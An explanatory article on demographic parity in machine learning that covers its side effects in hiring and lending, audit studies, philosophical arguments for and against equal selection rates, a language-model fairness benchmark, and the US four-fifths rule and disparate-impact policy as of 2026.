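Parity can also harm members of the group it is meant to help. Some developers use group membership to train a model for parity but not to make decisions about individuals. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed that such a model reaches parity by rewarding features that are more common in the disadvantaged group. This can hurt people in that group who lack those features and benefit people outside it who have them.

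They first simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience while women averaged five. Women also had longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. A method based on Zafar's covariance surrogate raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's, partly by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

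The second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues added artificial discrimination by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". The other features, such as country and research interests, gave only a weak indication of an applicant's sex, but the method still used them. In the half of the data set aside for testing, some 4,500 applications, it turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 were women with features more typical of male applicants, who would have been admitted without the attempt to help women.

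Separate thresholds for men and women avoid this problem, because they select the highest-scoring people within each group first. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the scores are the true probabilities, no other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate. On the admissions data, the ordinary model selected women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The method that hid applicants' sex could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. Closing the gap was the right correction here, since men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates before the researchers altered the labels.

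The results on public data were similar. On the Adult dataset, the method that hid the attribute left women's selection rate at 29% of men's, compared with 31% for an ordinary model. Separate thresholds raised it to 53% with the same accuracy, but they require the decision-maker to openly treat the groups differently, which the law may not allow.

Hiding the attribute also creates bad incentives. A developer can improve the results by adding features that reveal a person's sex but are unrelated to their ability. Applicants may also change what they apply for. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that an admissions model of this kind would favour people who apply to study human-computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over those who apply to study machine learning, which is male-dominated. A measure intended to help women would therefore lower a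 woman's chance of admission if she wanted to study machine learning.

### When equal lending rates lower credit scores

Even people who gain a favourable decision may be worse off later. Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score, but defaulting lowers it and may make it harder to borrow again. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled one round of lending to find out when equal selection rates help or harm the disadvantaged group.

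In their basic model, the expected change in the score of a borrower who repays with probability p is

p × gain from repaying − (1 − p) × loss from defaulting

and a refusal changes nothing. They assume that the lender takes a greater risk than the borrower. Suppose that a bad loan costs our lender six times what a good one earns, so it breaks even at a probability of 6/7, and that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score while defaulting subtracts 100. The borrower then breaks even at 2/3. An applicant with a probability of 0.8 would gain 20 points on average from a loan, but the lender would refuse because it would expect to lose money.

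Suppose also that group B consists of 120 people who would repay with a probability of 0.90, 40 with 0.80, 40 with 0.30 and 200 with 0.04. If the lender approves the best applicants first, the average score in group B changes as follows:

| Selection rate in group B | Loans | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (most profitable) | 120 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 160 | +12.5 |
| 42% | 168 | +11.4 |
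| 50% | 200 | +7.0 |
| 60% | 240 | −2.4 |

Parity at 40% or 42% is better for group B than the lender's most profitable policy. Parity at 50% is worse for group B, although its members get 80 more loans, because 40 of those loans go to people who will probably default. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. At 60% the group's average score falls, which they call active harm. Under their assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never causes active harm. The example also shows a risk in levelling up, since raising group B to group A's rate of 50% would leave its scores lower than if the gap remained.

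The approval rate the lender chooses depends on the groups' sizes. Suppose everyone it would approve in group A has a 0.9 chance of repaying, and count profit in units of what one repaid loan earns. Each percentage point added to the common rate means six more loans in A and four more in B. Up to 40%, each added point gains 1.8 units in A and loses 1.6 in B, so raising the rate is profitable. Beyond 40%, each added point loses 15.6 units in B, so the lender stops at 40%, which happens to be the best rate for group B.

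If only 5% of the applicants belonged to group B, each percentage point of lending would add 9.5 loans in A and half a loan in B. Beyond 40%, the lender would gain 2.85 units on A and lose 1.95 on B with each point, so it would continue to 50% and leave group B with the smaller improvement of 7.0 points. In general, parity is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses little by lending too much to it.

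Neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity is always better for borrowers. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can avoid active harm in some cases where parity causes it, if the groups' score distributions have the same shape but one group's scores are lower, and the probability of repayment rises linearly with the score. But equal opportunity can also make the lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximizing profit. Parity never does this when that group starts with the lower selection rate.

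The case for parity is stronger if the lender's scores underestimate how often group B repays, because the most profitable policy then approves too few of them and leaves more good borrowers for parity to reach. A lender that could predict how loans affect borrowers could instead maximise group B's average improvement directly, within a limit on lost profit. With enough money, the lender in the example would make 160 loans. Simulations with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but the model covers a single round of lending and leaves out what people do with the money.

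In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy would also be better for the lender, once its decisions have changed the pool of applicants. They compare two aims: reducing the difference between groups, and reducing the burden on the worse-off group, which is named after the philosopher John Rawls. The Rawlsian aim never lowers any group's approval rate. Under it, a lender that gave fairness little weight would have done better to give it more, provided that disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point would cost it less later if approved than if refused.

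Reducing the difference can lower the advantaged group's approval rate, so it also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. Measuring the lender's success by accuracy can also be misleading. Accuracy may improve because applicants become less qualified, as someone almost certain to default is easy to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a gain for the decision-maker does not show that borrowers are better off.

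### Testing whether smaller groups lose out

The examples so far show that adjusting a model can have unwanted effects. Two recent studies measured how often it does, though both mostly measured changes in predictions rather than in people's lives.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested four ways of making models fairer on four tasks from US census surveys, using 28 ways of splitting each dataset and five random seeds. When a method narrowed the demographic parity or equalized odds gap between races or between the sexes by at least one percentage point, Tomar checked the groups formed by combining race and sex, such as Black women. A case counted as a hidden regression if the corresponding gap between these smaller groups grew by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-served group fell by at least half a point.

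This happened in 69.9% of 31,154 cases, but it was also common without a fairness method. Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. When one of the pair had a smaller gap by race or sex, it met the definition of a hidden regression 55.0% of the time. The seed also determined which records the models used, so this baseline includes sampling error as well as chance in the methods.

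| Comparison | Hidden regressions |
|---|---|
| Change of random seed only | 55.0% |
| Reweighting the training data | 29.6% |
| Mixing records from different states and years | 36.2% |
| Mixing records from different racial or sex groups | 65.4% |
| Separate thresholds for equalized odds | 94.2% |

Most of the excess came from separate thresholds. These were set to achieve equalized odds, but their rate was just as high when the gap that narrowed was the parity gap (94.1% for race and 95.4% for sex). Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served group. Tomar concludes that this was levelling down, with every group losing a similar amount.

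Part of that loss has a different cause. The thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, while the other methods aimed at ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the loss was only 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst-served group. An auditor would also have rejected most of these models, because only 1.7% of the cases with separate thresholds came within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Of those 256 cases, 61.7% were hidden regressions, and the difference from 55.0% could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that this method can make a model worse for everyone, but weak evidence that a careful auditor would recommend such a model.

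### Large gaps and small gaps

Narla used Fairlearn to set separate thresholds for each group, aiming for demographic parity, on up to three kinds of model in each of eight evaluations. The thresholds reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2 and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 |
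| Health spending, logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Lending Club, logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| School mathematics, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 |

The five failures among the large gaps were mostly measurement problems. Four disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set. The fifth, in school mathematics, arose because the thresholds were chosen on training records that the random forest had almost memorised. Choosing them on separate records reduced the gap to 0.007. The results for small gaps are less certain because they come from only four cases in two datasets.

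The clearest example comes from the Lending Club data. The gradient boosting model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default 2.78 times as often as the richest quarter. The new thresholds brought that ratio to 0.97, but they did so by raising the share flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would treat poor and rich applicants alike but refuse both far more often. Among farm businesses, the share predicted to default similarly rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, though only 5% defaulted.

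But the parity constraint may not be the main cause. These thresholds were also chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, while the original models used a threshold of 0.5. With accurate probabilities and a default rate of 20%, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is 0.2, so maximising balanced accuracy without a parity constraint would also have flagged many more people. Narla did not test such a model, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

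Closing the gap worked best on the law school data, where the models predict whether students will pass the bar exam. In one of the two evaluations that used these data, the gap between white and minority students fell from about 0.33 to between 0.010 and 0.014 for all three models. The random forest lost only one percentage point of accuracy. Most students passed, so predicting failure for many more white students would have reduced its accuracy by much more. The model probably closed the gap by predicting more passes for minority students. The other two models lost about 15 points, which suggests that they closed the gap partly by predicting failure for many students who passed.

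## Whether equal selection rates are the right aim

Equal selection rates are easiest to defend when two groups are equally qualified but biased records make them look different. They are hardest to defend when the records are accurate and the decision should reflect a real difference between the groups, such as how common a disease is in each. Many cases fall in between, because the records are accurate but the difference they show has unjust causes. People who agree about the data can still disagree about what to do in these cases, because that is a moral question.

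### The argument for parity

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The recorded outcomes contain errors or reflect past injustice, so they make one group look less deserving than it is.
- The groups do not differ in what truly matters for the decision.
- The groups should therefore get favourable decisions at the same rate.

Sorelle Friedler and colleagues gave a well-known version of this argument in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a candidate's ability to sell, from observable substitutes, such as a CV or an interview. They then contrast two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the substitutes represent both groups about equally well. The second is that measurement exaggerates the difference between the groups, and people who believe this often also believe that the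 groups' real abilities are equal. Nobody can tell from the lender's data which assumption is right, because both concern qualities that cannot be observed directly.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) reduces these recommendations to the rule that parity should be enforced if and only if measurement is biased and the groups' real abilities are equal. Biased measurement alone is not enough. If the lender's records show repayment rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B, but group B's true rate is 50%, equal selection rates would overcorrect, since half of the recorded difference is real.

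Demographic parity has mathematical foundations, though it sounds like a moral rule. Friedler and colleagues call a decision "fair" if people with similar abilities get similar decisions, however they acquired those abilities. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) describe confusion over the word as common in the field, because lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists use it for different ideas.

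Some people want parity without believing that the groups are already equal. According to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), choosing parity expresses either an assumption about how the sensitive attribute relates to the outcome or a wish to intervene in favour of a group. Evidence can undermine the assumption, but intervening requires a moral argument and someone with the authority to act on it.

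### Whether the records are wrong

Records can disadvantage a group even when they are accurate. Hertweck and colleagues take an example from Reuben Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time when they were late, so that equally reliable people ended up with different credit histories, which is measurement bias. Another possible reason for the gap is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias", meaning circumstances that turn equal potential into unequal abilities.

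If measurement bias explains the whole difference, the recorded repayment rate of 40% for group B is too low, and 60% would repay on equal terms. If life's bias explains it, the recorded rate is accurate, and approving 60% of group B would mean at least 80 loans to people who default, which would hurt those borrowers as well as the lender.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* treats loan repayment as an outcome that a lender can realistically record without discrimination, but warns against assuming the same about past hiring decisions. Binns's example shows that even repayment records can be biased, though a lender could check for this by comparing how it treated late payments in each group.

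Papers on training models for parity do not always state which problem parity is meant to solve. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) choose parity partly because it does not depend on "labels that may encode historical bias". But in their illustration the label is whether an applicant repaid a past loan, and they train the model both to match that label and to meet parity. If they trust the label enough to train on it, this reason for choosing parity is weak.

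### Whether the groups are equal in what matters

Whether equal selection rates are the right aim depends on when in their lives people are compared. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish between people's innate potential, the abilities they have developed by the time of the decision, and the measurements of those abilities. Two groups can have equal potential at birth but unequal abilities at 25. For example, members of a poorer group may have less relevant experience when they apply for sales jobs because they had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships.

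Hertweck and colleagues revise the rule to cover such cases. They would enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust circumstances explain the difference. The word "unjust" is necessary because some differences may come from free choices or from influences that nobody considers wrong.

Philosophers disagree about which differences between groups are unjust. Luck egalitarians consider an inequality unjust if people are not responsible for it. On this view, almost any difference between groups with equal potential is suspect, since it is hard to see how a whole group could be responsible for making worse choices. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation, provided that social class does not influence them and that institutions give the worst-off the best prospects they can. Others hold that parents do nothing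 unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Two people could therefore accept the same explanation of a lender's data and still disagree about whether to equalise approval rates.

Assuming that groups have equal potential is not always safe either. For example, a genetic disease may be more common in one population. Spending more on screening that population treats groups unequally, but a luck egalitarian would approve because it reduces a disadvantage that nobody chose.

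### Whether equal rates follow

Even if both premises are true, equal rates may be wrong. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe congenital disorder that is more common in one group because poverty and discrimination force pregnant women in that group to live near polluting factories. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which children need it. Equal treatment rates would be a mistake here, even though the groups had equal potential and the difference between them is clearly unjust.

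Suppose each group has 10,000 pregnancies, and 300 children in the polluted area and 100 elsewhere would develop the disorder without treatment. Treating 2% of each group would leave 100 children with a preventable disorder and give 100 healthy children migraines. If predictions were perfect and treatment went only to those who would develop the disorder, nobody would have a reason to want a different decision. The injustice is the pollution, which equal treatment rates don't reduce.

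In their other example, Hertweck and colleagues argue for parity where there has been no past injustice. After a flood, rescuers must decide where to send drones. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, where each flight is less likely to save anyone. Sending the drones wherever they would save the most people leaves the suburban group with a much lower chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the groups should have the same chance, because everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody deserves a lower chance for living in a suburb.

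This example is less convincing, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, because equality could mean that many more people die. Suppose the groups are equally large, there are 110 flights, and each flight has a 50% chance of saving one person in the city but a 5% chance in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city would save 55 people on average. Equal chances of rescue would require 100 flights to the suburbs and 10 to the city, and would save only 10 people, five in each group. Splitting the flights equally would save about 30 people, nearly all in the city. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equality and the number of lives saved. The example therefore supports reducing the gap, but not necessarily to zero.

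The two examples differ in who benefits from being selected. The therapy helps only people who would have the disorder, whereas everyone in a flood needs rescuing. A loan is in between, because it usually helps people who can repay it and harms people who cannot. Hertweck and colleagues suggest judging fairness measures partly by how the decisions distribute benefits and harms.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, do this for college admissions. In one illustration they value completing college at 170,000 in money and count every other result as zero. If a college admits 80% of each group, but the completion rate among admitted students is 20 percentage points lower in one group, the average benefit per applicant differs by

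0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200

despite perfect demographic parity. If students who drop out are also left with debt, the difference could reach 36,800. Closing it would require higher completion rates in the disadvantaged group, for which the college would have to change what happens after admission. The amounts are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that everyone values a degree equally.

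### The perfect-predictor objection

Apart from careless selection, Moritz Hardt's main argument against parity in 2016 was that it can rule out the best possible predictions. A lender with perfect foresight could close its gap of 0.20 only by refusing people who would repay, approving people who would not, or both. Hardt's own example was an advertiser who could tell exactly who would buy a product. Showing the advertisement to those people would hardly be discrimination, even if more of them belonged to one group.

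Equalized odds avoids this problem, because a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. But this advantage is limited for models that make mistakes. If a lender meets equalized odds and then buys better data about group A only, its decisions become more accurate but no longer meet equalized odds, so requiring it can also prevent an improvement in accuracy.

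The objection also assumes that the recorded outcome is worth predicting, which a prejudiced employer's past decisions are not.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments against parity in two influential papers, by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and colleagues, and found them "rather weak". The examples of careless and hostile selection show that parity is not enough to make decisions fair, but they do not show that decisions can be fair without it. *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper by Dwork and colleagues, grants that parity is sometimes desirable, particularly because it stops proxies from carrying information about a person's group into the decision.

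### How much accuracy parity must cost

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned the perfect-predictor objection into a number. Their proof starts from a single group:

error rate ≥ |base rate − selection rate|

If 60% of group A would repay and the lender approves 42%, at least 18% of its decisions in group A must be wrong. The difference between the two base rates also cannot exceed the sum of three distances: from A's base rate to its selection rate, from there to B's selection rate, and from there to B's base rate. The middle distance is the gap, and the other two cannot exceed the groups' error rates. Therefore

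error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate difference − gap

For the lender at parity, the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0 = 0.20, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more.

A lender with perfect foresight can reach this limit exactly. If it approves the best 42% of each group, it makes the wrong decision on 18% of group A and 2% of group B. The two error rates add up to 20% at any common selection rate from 40% to 60%, but the rate determines how the errors are divided between the groups. The lender turns away 120 good borrowers in group A at a rate of 40%, and makes 80 bad loans in group B at 60%.

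The limit treats both groups equally, whatever their size. If group B were 5% of the applicants, the most accurate way to meet parity would be to approve 60% of each group. Only 1% of all decisions would be wrong, but they would all be in group B, where the error rate would be 20%.

For an imperfect model, the limit says little about the actual cost of parity. The lender's original decisions were wrong for 20% of group A and 16% of group B, a total of 36%, so the limit of 20% does not by itself require any more errors. Zhao and Gordon measured the cost on the Adult data by training a neural network against an adversary that tried to guess a person's sex. The last column applies their formula to the base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women:

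| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Gap (points) | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 16.9% |

A weight of 5 cut the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. The results agree with the theory, but a developer who looked only at the last row would greatly overestimate how much error must rise to get close to parity.

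### Errors against a biased record

Defenders of parity can reply that all these errors are measured against records, which can be wrong. Suppose 240 of the 400 people in group B would repay, but the records count 80 of them as bad risks because past lenders gave them no extra time. A model that matched the records perfectly would approve 160 people and refuse 80 who would have repaid. Its measured error rate in group B would be zero, but its true error rate would be 20%. The true repayment rate is 60% in both groups, so the limit from Zhao and Gordon falls to zero, and a lender that knew who would repay could have both parity and perfect accuracy.

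This is a good reply to the claim that parity must reduce accuracy. But it does not show that parity will improve accuracy, because parity fixes only the number of people approved. To approve 60% of group B, the lender must choose 80 more people from the 240 whom the records count as bad risks. If it chose at random, about 27 of the 80 would repay. It would make about 53 bad loans and still refuse 53 good borrowers, or about 107 errors in total, compared with 80 if it had followed the records. Parity reduces the number of true errors only if more than half of the extra 80 people would repay.

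Whether the lender can achieve this depends on the kind of bias. A lower threshold works if the bias affected everyone in the group about equally, as in the appraisal example from Weerts and colleagues. If the bias had affected only some members of the group, the employer would also have needed better data about them.

### Conflicts with other criteria

No useful model can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* illustrates the choice with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. It has 6,000 applicants from an experienced workforce, of whom 33% would repay on time, and 2,000 from a young workforce, of whom 10% would. Each cell gives the rate for experienced applicants and then for young ones:

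| Policy | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Equalized odds only | 43% and 34% | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% |

The policy that meets both criteria is no better than a lottery. The last policy is much more useful, but under it a young applicant who would not repay is about two and a half times as likely to pass as an experienced one.

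The paper also shows the conflict as a set of straight lines. If a group's selection rate is fixed, its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) must satisfy

TPR = selection rate ÷ base rate − (1 ÷ base rate − 1) × FPR

For our lender at a selection rate of 42%, this gives

A: TPR = 0.70 − 0.67 × FPR
B: TPR = 1.05 − 1.50 × FPR

The lines cross only where both rates are 42%, as they would be if the lender drew lots. If the lender moves away from that point to choose better borrowers, at least one of the two rates must differ between the groups.

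The paper recommends checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on parity. Parity is most attractive when decision-makers lack reliable data on outcomes, but they need that data to measure base rates, so the advice is hardest to follow in those cases.

Calibration conflicts with parity only if parity applies to the scores rather than to approvals. If the lender gave both groups an average score of 0.52, it would understate repayment in group A by 8 percentage points and overstate it in group B by 12. But it could keep the calibrated scores and equalise approval rates by using a separate threshold for each group. It would then openly accept riskier applicants from group B, instead of changing the scores to hide the difference in risk.

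Zhao and Gordon recount earlier proofs that equalized odds and calibration are also incompatible when base rates differ and the model is imperfect. Giving up parity would therefore not remove every conflict, and incompatibility with another criterion is not a fault specific to parity. Someone has to choose among the criteria, and each needs its own moral defence.

### Whether fairness requires any of these criteria

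The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair prediction can violate nearly all of the usual criteria. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the probability is above one half.

Suppose that in room A, 50 people have a coin with a 90% chance of landing heads and 50 have a coin with a 10% chance. In room B, 80 people have a 60% coin and 20 have a 10% coin. On average, half of the coins in each room land heads. A predictor that knows each coin's chance of heads, and predicts heads when that chance is above 50%, will predict heads for 50% of the people in room A and 80% in room B, so it violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds, since the expected false positive rates are 10% and 64%.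 It is calibrated, because coins labelled 60% land heads 60% of the time. The predictor uses the best possible information about each person's coin and ignores the room, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Hedden concluded that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

Hedden's coin example is strong evidence against treating parity as a requirement for every fair prediction, but weaker evidence about loans or jobs. Nobody made the coins in room B worse by discriminating against the people who hold them, and nobody gains or loses anything from a prediction of heads. A lender's scores could be fair as predictions even if lending by those scores alone were unjust. Someone who wants parity as a remedy for past discrimination can therefore accept Hedden's argument and still ask the lender to use different thresholds for different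 groups.

### Questions where treating groups alike is the mistake

Research on language models gives another reason to doubt that differences between groups are always a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups the same. Only three both require a model to recognise a difference between groups and make clear whether the question is about facts or values.

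DiscrimEval, one of the older benchmarks, consists of questions about whether people who are identical except for age, gender and race should get a loan, a job or some other benefit. Demographic parity is a slightly different test, because it compares whole groups and allows similar individuals to get different decisions. But in both, a lower rate of favourable answers for one group counts as a sign of unfairness.

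The right answer to some questions depends on the group. A synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, but most employers may not choose staff by religion. A shop that bans headwear may forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Wang and colleagues also report that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrongly answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

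They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers based on facts about religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four are normative, which means that the answers depend on values, such as which costumes amount to cultural appropriation. They used two measures:

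difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + unnecessary distinctions)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly does so in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing would score one third on both. A model that always treats groups the same has a difference awareness of zero, but it could get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts every difference in treatment as bias.

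Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on two older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that a nearly perfect score on the older benchmarks did not show that a model could tell when groups differ.

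Instructions to be fair often made the answers worse. Wang and colleagues added four kinds of debiasing prompt, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, to questions for three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, especially on the normative benchmarks. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was when the prompt was added. The questions about asylum were the exception, possibly because the prompts made models more likely to choose a group that could claim asylum instead of denying it to both.

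The descriptive results are stronger evidence because the answers have a factual basis. A low score on a normative benchmark may only mean that the model's answers reflect different values. One of these benchmarks has questions about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or white Americans in a given occupation. Wang and colleagues count favouring an underrepresented marginalised group as correct, but many people would disagree. The benchmark also shows that equal representation and equal treatment can conflict, since an employer may have to treat groups differently to bring their shares closer together.

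All eight benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and at least four are specific to the United States, so they may not predict how models behave in open-ended conversations or in other countries. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged models to notice group differences. These prompts raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models distinguished between groups on more questions where they should not have.

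## The gap in law and audits

American regulators were comparing groups' selection rates three decades before machine learning researchers began using the gap. Since 1978, federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a hiring practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The rule helps officials decide which employers to examine. It does not define unlawful discrimination, although many papers and software packages have used it as if it did.

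### A screen for employers

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures and covers race, sex and ethnic groups. If an employer hires 50% of the applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.60, and agencies would generally regard that as evidence of "adverse impact". The second group's rate would have to reach 40% to pass.

The law behind the guidelines is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer can break this law without meaning to, by using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps of a typical case:

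1. The plaintiff shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

A ratio below 0.8 can help the plaintiff only with the first step, and may not be enough even for that. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The plaintiff must also show that the practice caused the difference, and choose a suitable population for comparison. For women firefighters in Brooklyn, that could be the people of Brooklyn or of the whole city, from which the fire service recruits. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

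### How a guideline became a definition

Watkins and colleagues trace the misreading to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined disparate impact in a dataset as

P(yes | minority) ÷ P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

They reconstruct the changes that turn the guideline into this formula:

- Evidence that may prompt an investigation becomes the definition of disparate impact.
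- Employment decisions become yes-or-no decisions of any kind.
- Race, sex and ethnic groups become any characteristic with two values.
- The majority replaces the group with the highest selection rate as the standard of comparison.

The first change is the most serious legally, because it drops the questions of cause, business need and alternatives. The last two can change the number. Suppose an employer hires 40% of white applicants, 50% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants, with equally many Asian and Black applicants. Merging the two minorities gives a selection rate of 40% and a ratio of 1.00 to the white rate. Under the guideline, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.60 (30% divided by 50%).

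Software spread the formula. In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness tools and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Some flagged any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.25, so the order of the groups in the ratio didn't matter. One of these, Aequitas, also applied the range to other measures, such as false positive rates. Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but a data scientist who found none there took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 instead.

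Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* now calls the 0.8 threshold "wrong in many scenarios" and warns that passing it can create an unjustified feeling of legal safety. It also says the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. That is right about the legal meaning of 0.8, but the ratio is still a sensible way to compare selection rates in lending or housing, as long as the result is not called a legal finding.

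### The same rates under three tests

The four-fifths rule can disagree with the research convention that a gap below 0.1 is acceptable, and a significance test can disagree with both. The last two columns of this table show whether a chi-squared test, one of the tests that courts commonly accept, would find a difference at the usual 5% level:

| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap | 0.1 convention | Significant, 100 people per group | Significant, 1,000 per group |
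|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | Fail | 0.20 | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| 12% and 6% | 0.50 | Fail | 0.06 | Pass | No | Yes |
| 90% and 75% | 0.83 | Pass | 0.15 | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| 60% and 55% | 0.92 | Pass | 0.05 | Pass | No | Yes |

The rule and the convention give different results when the groups' selection rates are 12% and 6%, or 90% and 75%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 55% differ by more than chance would explain, so a plaintiff could have usable evidence against an employer that meets both fixed limits.

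### Federal policy in 2026

The US government has turned against the disparate-impact theory of liability, but applicants can still sue employers under it. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 not to enforce rules against practices with unintended discriminatory effects. The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

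On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the new standard in the opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an employer could defend a test as reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the test directly caused the disparity, and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

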